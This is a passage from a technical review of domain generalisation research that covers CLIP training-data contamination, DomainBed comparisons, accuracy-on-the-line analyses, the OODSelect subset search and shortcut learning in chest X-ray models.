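Deleting the closest matches to each test sketch still leaves millions of other sketches in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of overlap. Sample contamination means that the training data contain copies or near-copies of test images. Domain contamination means that the training data contain images of a kind that was meant to be new to the model, such as sketches, even if none of them matches a test image.

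Removing a whole domain requires deciding which images belong to it. The 2023 study did not attempt this, and gave tattoos and small sketches on objects in a photograph as examples of the difficulty. For the 2024 study, an annotator sorted 19,000 web images by texture, labelling them natural if the texture was fine and realistic, renditions if it was flat or simplified, and ambiguous if it was mixed. The researchers trained classifiers on most of these labels and ran them on a de-duplicated version of LAION with about 200 million images. They kept only the images that the classifiers were very confident about, which left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

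They trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million images. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained the wrong kind of image. In a sample of 1,000 images from a test set of paintings, for example, 101 were natural images. The table gives average accuracy across the cleaned test sets:

| Training images (57 million in each case) | Natural test images | Test renditions |
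|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions and none on natural images. Putting back clear renditions alone was enough to restore accuracy (second row), so the strict filter's removal of ambiguous images, such as collages, does not explain the loss. The natural-only model scored 22.0% on renditions in the original, uncleaned test sets, where stray photographs inflated its score.

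The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible because CLIP needed training images of the same kind as the test images, but not copies of them. For a test sketch of a dog, for example, the 2023 procedure deleted the most similar web sketches, but CLIP could still learn from other sketches how a few lines represent fur or a leg. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their classifiers on the most heavily pruned training set from 2023 and found that at least 6.4% of it, or more than 11 million images, still consisted of renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before pruning.

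The 2024 experiments used far fewer images than CLIP models normally train on. The relative loss from removing renditions was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so adding more photographs alone would probably not eliminate it. But the experiments covered only one pair of domains, and the method requires a domain that a classifier can recognise. It would be much harder to find every web image that resembles the "unusual" photographs in some other tests.

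### Do other drawing styles help with sketches?

Web data might also help less directly, if a model that has seen paintings and clip art does better on sketches. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on controlled mixtures of styles, keeping the training sets similar in size, and tested it on sketches of a fixed group of classes.

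| Training images in addition to natural ones | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Clip art, infographics, paintings and quick doodles | 30.1% |
| The same four styles, plus sketches of some other possible answers | 28.1% |
| The same four styles, plus sketches of things that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
| The same four styles, plus sketches of all classes, including those tested | 44.3% |

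Other styles, with no sketches among them, provided a little under half of the total improvement. Whether this counts as generalising to a new domain depends on how finely one divides domains. Mayilvahanan and colleagues group clip art, paintings and sketches as renditions, so by their definition the training data for the model in the second row was already contaminated.

Surprisingly, adding sketches made the model slightly worse at sketches (third row). Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut. If the only sketches in training show cats and chairs, a model can learn that every sketch is of a cat or a chair, and then misclassify a sketch of a dog. The fourth row supports this, since sketches of things that were not possible answers could not mislead the model in the same way, and adding them raised accuracy considerably. However, models failed on the quick doodles even after training on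 all the other styles.

These studies were possible because LAION is public. When developers keep a model's training data secret, outsiders can only look for signs of overlap in the model's behaviour. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, deliberately contaminated open vision-language models with popular benchmarks and found that existing detection methods either missed the contamination or gave inconsistent results. Their own method makes controlled changes to the test items and checks whether the model still succeeds, which the contaminated models did not. The method is meant to detect leaked test items, so a model trained on millions of similar images, but not on the test items themselves, might well pass.

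### Holding out whole datasets

Text benchmarks have a related problem when researchers pool several datasets and shuffle them before splitting, because a model can then do well by recognising which dataset an example came from.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the effect for classifiers that flag malicious prompts to a language model. Its benchmark contains about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Ordinary cross-validation shuffles the prompts and splits them into five parts, and each part serves once as the test set for a classifier trained on the other four. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains the classifier on 17 datasets and tests it on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset. This is domain generalisation with datasets as the domains, so the held-out dataset may not be used to tune the classifier.

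The score is the probability that the classifier rates a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. It was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out, so the classifier put about 4 in 1,000 such pairs in the wrong order in the first test and 88 in 1,000 in the second. Fomin repeated the comparison with classifiers built on four language models and found drops of 8.0 to 16.5 points.

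Six of the benchmark's datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a classifier can label these prompts correctly by identifying which dataset they came from. A separate classifier identified the dataset correctly 96.6% of the time. But this shortcut cannot fully explain the gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

Part of the fall from 0.996 to 0.912 may occur because the score pools the outputs of separately trained classifiers, and one classifier's scores may run higher than another's. Accuracy on individual datasets doesn't require comparing classifiers, and it also fell when the dataset was held out, by 1 to 25 points on the six datasets with official test sets. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on which dataset is new. Leave-one-dataset-out testing also requires the datasets to be separate,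 and Fomin merged two that shared the same system prompts before running it.

### Reasoning gains that fade with distance

Even a test set with no leaked items can be too similar to the training data to reveal much. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied language models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another on its test problems, then gave both copies the test.

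Training on the test problems improved scores by almost the same amount as training on the training problems. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 68.8% before this training and 74.0% after training on either set. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two sets are so alike that researchers can no longer learn much about generalisation from an "unseen" test.

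Their own comparison suggests another explanation, that reinforcement learning may be a poor way to memorise answers because it rewards only the final result. When they instead trained the same model to imitate written answers, it scored 64.2% after training on the test problems and at most 42.0% after training on the training problems, so the test problems did contain something to memorise.

They therefore also tested the models on less similar problems. They pooled 44,785 problems from four benchmarks and used a text-comparison model to place problems with similar wording and content close together. They trained on 2,000 problems from the centre of one cluster, then tested on five groups of 80 problems at increasing distances. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with the same model before training:

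| Distance from the training problems | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Closest | +2.25 points | +7.25 points |
| Second | +1.25 | +6.50 |
| Third | 0.00 | +5.00 |
| Fourth | −1.00 | +1.25 |
| Farthest | −3.75 | −2.50 |

The losses in the last row are only two or three problems out of 80, so they are weak evidence that the training did harm. The steady decline in both models is better evidence that the benefit was local. The meaning of "distant" is less clear. One of the four benchmarks consists of healthcare questions, so the most distant problems may come from a different subject, where few people would expect mathematics practice to help. Both models are also small and belong to one family, Qwen2.5. Larger models trained on more varied problems might keep their gains on more distant problems.

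## Comparisons of many methods and models on shared benchmarks

Papers that propose a new way of training for unseen domains usually report that it beats ERM, but these reports are hard to compare because each research group picks its own datasets, networks and settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore ran ERM and eight specialised methods under the same conditions in their testbed, DomainBed, and none of the eight was clearly better than ERM. Other researchers have compared large numbers of trained networks and found that the ones with the best ID accuracy usually have the best OOD accuracy too. These results suggest that a developer who wants a robust model should simply build a more accurate one, though several later studies dispute this.

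### ERM against eight specialised methods

DomainBed's first release contains seven image datasets. Researchers created the domains in Coloured MNIST and Rotated MNIST by colouring or rotating handwritten digits. PACS consists of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, such as dogs and guitars. VLCS combines four older collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita contains pictures of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at four locations. Office-Home and DomainNet show objects in several visual styles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain of a dataset for testing, trained on the others, and repeated this for every domain.

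The specialised methods include IRM, group DRO (with domains in place of groups) and adversarial training that makes the domain hard to predict from a network's inner activations. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of those activations across domains. Mixup trains on blends of two images from different domains, with their labels blended in the same proportions.

Every method has settings that somebody must choose, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing them is incomplete. They compared three rules:

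1. Training-domain validation keeps the model that is most accurate on held-back data from the training domains.
2. Leave-one-domain-out validation holds out each training domain in turn and keeps the settings with the best average accuracy on the held-out domains.
3. Test-domain validation keeps the model that does best on labelled data from the test domain. They include it only for comparison and allow each method 20 tries.

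The table shows average accuracy over all seven datasets:

| Rule for choosing settings | ERM | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD, another feature-matching method) |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) |

Repeating the whole study three times with fresh random choices required training 45,900 networks. Under every rule, the best specialised method beat ERM by less than one point. Some specialised methods did much worse than ERM on particular datasets. On DomainNet, for instance, group DRO scored 33.7% and ERM 41.2%.

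ERM also beat the best results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz could find in earlier papers on four of the datasets, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%) and Office-Home (67.5% against 65.5%). They suspect that this was due to a larger network, more varied data augmentation and careful tuning. Earlier papers had often used ResNet-18, which is smaller than DomainBed's ResNet-50. Some of the progress those papers reported may therefore have been over a weak baseline.

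Methods that match ERM can still perform poorly. On Terra Incognita, every method tuned on the training domains got about half of the images wrong. In *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, Wang, Wu and Zhang attribute the disappointing results to the small number of training domains, and prove that a low error on new domains can require many training domains. This explanation is plausible, since PACS has only three training domains at a time. The small number of domains also means that DomainBed can't show how the specialised methods would compare with ERM given hundreds of training domains.

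### How tuning on the test domain inflates a result

On Coloured MNIST, a researcher can make IRM look excellent or useless by changing only the rule for choosing settings. The table gives averages over the three colour domains, and the corresponding figures for Terra Incognita:

| Dataset and method | Tuned on training domains | Tuned on test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, IRM | 51.8% | 70.2% |
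| Coloured MNIST, ERM | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| Terra Incognita, IRM | 47.9% | 50.9% |
| Terra Incognita, ERM | 47.2% | 52.7% |

Tuning IRM on the test domain and ERM in the ordinary way would give IRM a lead of 18.2 points on Coloured MNIST. If neither method were tuned on the test domain, ERM would lead by 0.2 points. On Terra Incognita, tuning only IRM on the test domain would give it a lead of 3.7 points, but ERM leads by 1.8 points when both are tuned that way.

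It is hard to know how many published results were inflated in this way. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that some papers did not describe how their authors chose the settings, so those authors may have used the test data. Mucsányi and colleagues analysed one such method and showed that this did happen at least once.

Information about the test domain can also leak in before tuning starts. Most researchers begin with a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, so a test domain of photographs is not really unseen. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) finds this effect most clearly when the test domain closely resembles ImageNet, and not at all when the two are rather different. Training from scratch would be safest, but PACS and VLCS are too small for that, and developers rarely work that way. *NICO++* (2023) presents a benchmark meant partly to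 reduce leakage through model selection, but a better benchmark can't fully solve the problem because researchers can still tune on whatever test labels they have.

### Natural shifts and several kinds of input

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that their own datasets were realistic. They pointed out that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would just collect and label a few. They suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test.

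WILDS, a collection of datasets from 2021, includes Camelyon, where the task is to find tumours in tissue slides from hospitals that contributed no training data. Other WILDS datasets contain satellite images, pictures of wild animals, and online comments that a model has to classify as toxic or non-toxic. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), neither IRM nor a deep-network version of CORAL improved on ERM on any of the datasets in that comparison. The paper contrasts this with the excellent results reported on Coloured MNIST.

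The contrast may arise because specialised methods are too weak to deal with natural shortcuts, or because the natural datasets contain few shortcuts that stop working in the test domain. Comparing average accuracies isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

The most recent large comparison is a little kinder to specialised methods. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks that combine several kinds of input, such as video, sound and optical flow (the apparent motion between frames). They tested ERM and eight specialised methods, choosing settings by validation on the training domains. For comparison, they also trained an "oracle" directly on data from the target domain:

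| Task | Inputs | ERM | Best specialised method | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens | Video, sound, flow | 63.0% | 68.1% | 74.5% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | Video, sound, flow | 67.9% | 71.4% | 91.7% |
| Faults in motors | Vibration, sound | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | Video, sound, text | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

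Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over ERM, but their results support a somewhat more favourable conclusion. When they trained on several domains, three of the eight methods (MOOSA, CMRF and JAT) had higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten combinations of dataset and inputs. MOOSA's lead ranged from 1.0 to 8.3 points. But these methods add training tasks or objectives that might also improve accuracy when there is no domain shift, so the gains may not come from handling domain shift better.

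No method was consistently the best. MBCD had the highest accuracy on kitchen actions from video and sound, but the lowest of all nine methods on motor faults. A developer with a new task would have little basis for choosing it over ERM. The gap between these methods and the oracle is large, but some of it is unavoidable because the oracle was trained on data that a developer would not have in advance.

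### Accuracy on the line and effective robustness

When Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set, they found a nearly linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original and new test sets. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, showed that the pattern is more general. They found strong correlations between ID and OOD accuracy on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on satellite and wildlife images from WILDS, and on a synthetic task of estimating the pose of objects. The correlations held across architectures, hyperparameters, training set sizes and training durations. They were weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for the tissue slides in Camelyon.

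Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a point gained near the top is worth more than one gained in the middle. Researchers therefore usually transform accuracies with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, before looking for a line. Accuracy on the line then means that, for every model $f$ and for some constants $a>0$ and $b$,

$$\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)\big)\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)\big)+b$$

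With $a=1$ and $b=-0.6$, for example, the line predicts the following accuracies:

| ID accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| 80% | 60% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 95% | 85% |

Effective robustness is a model's actual OOD accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its ID accuracy. Suppose one model scores 95% ID and 85% OOD, and another scores 90% and 80%. If the line predicts OOD accuracies of 85% for the first and 75% for the second, the first has an effective robustness of zero and the second has 5 points, even though the first is more accurate on the OOD data.

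Effective robustness is useful for identifying methods that do something other than raise accuracy in general. It is of little use for choosing a model, since most users would prefer one with higher overall accuracy, even if its effective robustness is lower. It also depends on treating the right data as in-distribution. CLIP has very high effective robustness on sketches when ImageNet is the reference, but much of this robustness comes from the drawings in CLIP's own training data.

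If the line were dependable, a developer could also estimate a model's accuracy at a new site without labelling any data there. *ODP Bench* (2025) compares methods for making such estimates on 29 OOD datasets and 1,444 models. According to the paper, earlier tests rarely included domain generalisation datasets, so the methods' reliability on the shifts in those datasets was largely unknown.

### Is better ordinary accuracy enough?

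On an optimistic reading, these results suggest that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. A harmful shortcut would raise ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy, so models that relied on it would fall below the line or even reverse its slope, but the line usually holds. If so, developers can concentrate on larger networks, more data and careful training, which they would want anyway, and need not collect domain labels or worry about invariance. DomainBed fits this reading, since carefully trained ERM did as well as any other method tested.

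This is often sound practical advice. If a developer knows nothing about the new data, the model with the best ID accuracy is a reasonable first choice. But even the best available model may be too inaccurate to use.

The inference that shortcuts are rare is weaker, because a straight line can appear when every model relies on the same shortcut. In Coloured MNIST, for example, colour predicts the correct label for 85% of training images and 10% of test images. If every model classifies a random half of the images by colour and the other half by shape, the models can differ only in how accurately they classify by shape. A model that is right about 65% of shapes scores 75% in training and 37.5% at test, and one that is right about 75% scores 80% and 42.5%. Test accuracy rises by one point for each point of training accuracy, so the models fall on a perfectly straight line even though each loses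 37.5 points because it relies on colour.

The strength of the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy therefore depends heavily on which models are compared. It can be strong across networks that range from poor to excellent even if ID accuracy is useless for choosing among the best few. For example, D'Amour and colleagues compared networks that were identical except for their random seeds, and accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted accuracy on pixelated ones. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews work that found no strong positive correlation on some real datasets when the set of models was more varied.

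### Noisy labels can reverse the line

Label errors can turn a positive correlation into a negative one without any change in the shift itself. Coloured MNIST again gives a simple illustration. This time the models all read shapes perfectly but differ in how often they go by colour instead:

| Share of images judged by colour | ID, 25% of labels flipped | OOD, 25% of labels flipped | ID, no labels flipped | OOD, no labels flipped |
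|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Half | 80% | 42.5% | 92.5% | 55% |
| All | 85% | 10% | 85% | 10% |

The model with the best ID accuracy also has the best OOD accuracy when all the labels are correct, but the worst when a quarter of them are flipped. The reversal happens once more than 15% of the labels are flipped, because colour is wrong 15% of the time in training and therefore becomes a better predictor of the recorded label than shape.

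The same reversal can occur with correct labels if the intended feature is hard to detect. For example, a network may be right 75% of the time when it uses a faint sign of disease on an X-ray, but 85% of the time when it uses an obvious piece of equipment in the picture.

Noise can also disrupt the linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy through memorisation. Large networks often fit every training label, including the wrong ones, which requires using incidental details that distinguish a mislabelled example from its neighbours. Those details may hardly affect predictions on ID data, but if they vary more in the OOD data, they cause errors there, and the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy can become negative. Datasets collected automatically from the web or labelled cheaply are likely to have this problem.

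*Understanding Domain Generalization* reports that some specialised methods resist label noise, but finds no clear overall gain in performance over ERM.

### Which benchmarks can expose a shortcut?

A benchmark can penalise a shortcut only if the shortcut works worse than the intended feature in the test domain. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. When these conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier paper from the same group, describes one such condition, which is that the correlation between the spurious feature and the label must reverse, or at least become much noisier, in the new data.

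Coloured MNIST with its usual label noise shows what "much noisier" means. The outcome depends on how often colour is right at test:

| Colour is right at test | Shape rule at test | Colour rule at test | Rule with the better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 80% | Colour |
| 60% | 75% | 60% | Shape |
| 10% | 75% | 10% | Shape |

The first row has a real distribution shift, and the colour rule's accuracy falls from 85% in training to 80%. The colour rule is still more accurate than the shape rule, so a researcher who used this benchmark to compare methods would reward reliance on colour. For the benchmark to work, colour must become less reliable than shape, though it need not become misleading.

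Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if its shifts do not include harmful changes in spurious correlations. They audited leading datasets, including ones from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still show accuracy on the line, which suggests that they are misspecified. This would also explain why ERM so often does best, since it uses every correlation in the training data, which works well on these benchmarks. They list the few datasets that are well specified, and advise benchmark designers to look for natural events, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation abruptly.

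Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example of a failure that a misspecified benchmark could miss. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show one. A model that relies on the tube would do well at any hospital where most X-rays come from patients already in treatment. It would miss the patients without a tube, who most need the diagnosis.

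Results depend on the training domains as well as the test domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports the effect of adding one of two training domains to the usual Coloured MNIST test. When colour predicted the label in the usual direction in the added domain, accuracy in the reversed domain remained far below accuracy elsewhere. When colour predicted the label in the opposite direction, accuracy in the worst domain was much closer to accuracy in the others. With the second change, the reversed domain was no longer a serious test, because the network had already trained on data in which the colour shortcut failed.

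Whether a benchmark is misspecified depends on what it is used for. If every shortcut still works at a second hospital, data from that hospital are the right test of how well a model will work there, but a poor test of whether the model uses the lungs or the tube. A researcher who uses only benchmarks on which the line fails will learn which methods resist shortcuts, but can't conclude that harmful shortcuts are common.

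The line is also ambiguous as a way to diagnose a benchmark, because it can mean either that the shift leaves shortcuts intact or that the models being compared rely on them equally. In the example where every model judged half the images by colour, the line held even though the correlation between colour and label reversed completely at test. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues' audit is good evidence that these benchmarks often fail to separate robust methods from fragile ones, but weaker evidence that the underlying shifts are harmless.

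### Subsets on which better models do worse

A harmful shortcut might affect only some of the images in a test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed an algorithm, OODSelect, that searches for such images within existing benchmarks. It works in four steps:

1. Train many different networks on the ID data and measure each one's ID accuracy on held-out examples.
2. Record whether each network classifies each OOD example correctly.
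3. Search for a subset of $S$ OOD examples on which the correlation between the networks' ID accuracy and their accuracy on the subset is as low as possible.
4. Calculate the correlation again for networks that played no part in the search.

There are far too many subsets to check one by one. OODSelect therefore gives each example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

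$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}},\,\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}^{s}\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The first term is the correlation across networks, calculated from the transformed accuracies. The second penalises weights that do not add up to the chosen size $S$. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 networks for each dataset. They used 60% of the networks for the search, 20% to choose among its results and the last 20% for the final measurement.

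Their strongest example comes from chest X-rays. They trained 1,800 networks on four public collections to recognise whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a single institution. On the full test set the correlation was 0.85, a clear case of accuracy on the line. The table compares subsets of different sizes:

| X-rays in subset | Chosen by OODSelect | Chosen at random | Most often misclassified |
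|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The last column is a check on whether OODSelect merely finds difficult or mislabelled images. If nearly every network fails on an image, better networks can't do noticeably worse on it than others, so a set of such images should show a correlation near zero, and it usually did. The chest X-rays are a partial exception, with correlations down to −0.44 for some subset sizes, but OODSelect's subsets had far stronger negative correlations.

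Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal of the line. By that standard, the largest reversed subset was more than half of the data in one of seven cases, the chest X-rays, where it had 55,000 images, or 77% of the total. It was about 47% for online comments, 41% and 27% for two hospitals in Camelyon, 30% for VLCS, 25% for Terra Incognita and 6% for PACS.

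In some datasets, the selected images have recognisable features in common. In Terra Incognita, OODSelect selected bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, and left out those standing in the centre of the picture in daylight, as they often do in the training data. For the X-rays, the researchers had clinical records. A category of pleural conditions (the pleura is the lining of the lung) was present in 68% of the selected subset and 61% of the full set. The subset also showed statistically significant differences in sex, race and the presence of medical devices.

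### Does choosing the subset afterwards weaken the conclusion?

Someone who chooses examples after seeing the results can find a subset that supports almost any claim. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered it mainly by testing their subset on the final 20% of networks, which they had kept out of the search. If the search had exploited chance errors of particular networks, the negative correlation should have vanished on the others. It changed in strength but survived even when the two sets of networks had different architectures, so better networks do tend to fail on these images.

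The size of the subsets is easier to misread. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* describes some of the best models at the first hospital as the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second. For the subset of 55,000 X-rays, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report correlations of −0.46 and −0.60 in two separate analyses, so ID accuracy accounts for only about 21% to 36% of the variation between networks. Better networks also need not do worse on every image in the subset, because the search can add neutral images until the correlation is almost gone. If better networks lost 5 points on 15,000 of the X-rays and did as well as the others on the remaining 40,000, they would still be worse on average across all 55,000.

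Correlation also doesn't measure how large the loss is. Suppose one network scores 70% on a subset with 77% of the images and 50% on the rest, while a second network, with better ID accuracy, scores 69% and 60%. The second is worse on most of the images, but only by one point, and its overall accuracy is higher (66.9% against 65.4%). A hospital would probably prefer the second network, but would have reason to hesitate if the loss were larger or fell on patients whose illness was more urgent.

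Most importantly, a reversed subset doesn't prove that a shortcut caused the reversal. The X-ray collections differ in their labelling guidelines, among other things. A network that had learned the training collections' guidelines especially well would make more "errors" on borderline X-rays that the new institution labels differently. This is concept shift, and it would produce the same negative correlation in every architecture. The check with the most misclassified images doesn't rule it out, since weaker networks would get many of the borderline cases right by accident.

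Vision-language models that had not been explicitly trained on these datasets showed strong positive correlations on the same subsets, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon, with 0.94 on the chest X-rays. This is evidence against simple labelling errors in the new data, because if the labels were simply wrong, better vision-language models should have scored worse on these subsets too. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues caution that these models may have seen the public datasets during training, and they do not treat the result as evidence of robustness.

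The descriptions of the subsets are the weakest part of the evidence. A rise in pleural conditions from 61% to 68% is too small to explain why the correlation reverses. The researchers also asked language and vision-language models to describe the selected images, and the models proposed "x-ray or radiographic" as one difference for VLCS, a dataset of ordinary photographs. The researchers acknowledge that the results were inconsistent. They show that subsets of different sizes share many images, which is evidence that the search is stable, but a stable subset may still have no meaning that a doctor would recognise.

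Choosing the subset afterwards therefore only slightly weakens the claim that averages hide systematic failures, but it casts more doubt on the claim that those failures come from shortcuts. A stricter control would be to run the same search on held-out ID data, where the correlations are the same as in training, and measure how large a reversed subset it finds. Researchers could also use each subset to form hypotheses by identifying a feature that is common in it, then change that feature in the images and check whether the predictions change.

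### Comparing scores with known shortcuts

In some tasks, researchers already know which shortcuts models tend to use, so they can check whether OOD scores reveal them. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) do this for question answering in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* They compare models' results on OOD datasets with the models' reliance on specific shortcuts documented in earlier work, to challenge the common assumption that a score on an unfamiliar dataset reflects the failures that could occur in actual use.

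The assumption could fail if the same shortcut works on both datasets. Suppose a model answers a question about a passage by picking the name closest to words that also appear in the question. This works on any dataset whose writers made up questions by rewording a sentence from the passage. A second dataset might have different topics and writers, but if the shortcut still worked, the model would get a good OOD score despite a serious fault. Its score would fall on a third dataset whose questions shared no wording with the passages, but those questions might also be harder, so the fall alone would not identify the cause.

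Measuring reliance directly avoids this confusion, but only for shortcuts that somebody has thought of. OODSelect does not need a list of suspected shortcuts, but it requires labels for the new data and hundreds of trained networks, and it can return thousands of images without indicating what is wrong with them.

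## Studies of systems moved to new sites or put into use

Benchmarks only imitate what happens when a hospital or wildlife reserve installs a system trained elsewhere. Studies of real installations are more realistic, but they give researchers less control over what changes. The medical studies mostly report the area under the curve (AUC), which Fomin also used for malicious prompts. Here it measures how well a system ranks patients with a disease above those without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

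### A pneumonia detector in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient care network in Indiana. They trained networks on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept Indiana's for testing. If a test at the home hospital were a reliable guide, the AUC should have been similar elsewhere:

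| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital did significantly worse at the other. They also did worse on the Indiana X-rays, but not significantly. Only 39 of those 3,807 X-rays showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real decline.

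The best score in the table, 0.931, is misleading because it was measured on pooled X-rays from two hospitals. The same network scored only 0.733 and 0.805 on the hospitals separately. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's, so a network could rank the pooled X-rays fairly well just by recognising the hospital. A rule that used only each hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

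A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. It used the technicians' metal token, but covering the token would not have hidden the hospital. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough on their own to identify NIH with at least 95% confidence.

To find out whether pneumonia detectors exploit this information, Zech and colleagues built five datasets that differed only in how pneumonia was distributed between the hospitals. Each had 10,000 patients from either hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%:

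| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital an image came from was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the networks did better on images from the hospitals they were trained on and worse on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, although it doesn't show which parts of the image they used to recognise the hospital. The network trained on all the data from both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana, despite the large difference in pneumonia rates between the two. Perhaps the benefit of more varied data outweighed the harm from the shortcut, but with 39 cases it is hard to tell, since the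 AUC's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

Even where it was trained, a network can rely on cues other than signs of disease. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department had portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell every time which of the two departments an image came from. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could use the department to help predict it.

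### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

Chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs give a network a shortcut that would still work at most hospitals. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist who reviewed the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then checked the test set and found a drain in 80% of the collapsed lungs.

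The network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.87, matching earlier work. But its AUC was 0.94 for cases with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. When it reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time for cases with a drain and 60% for those without.

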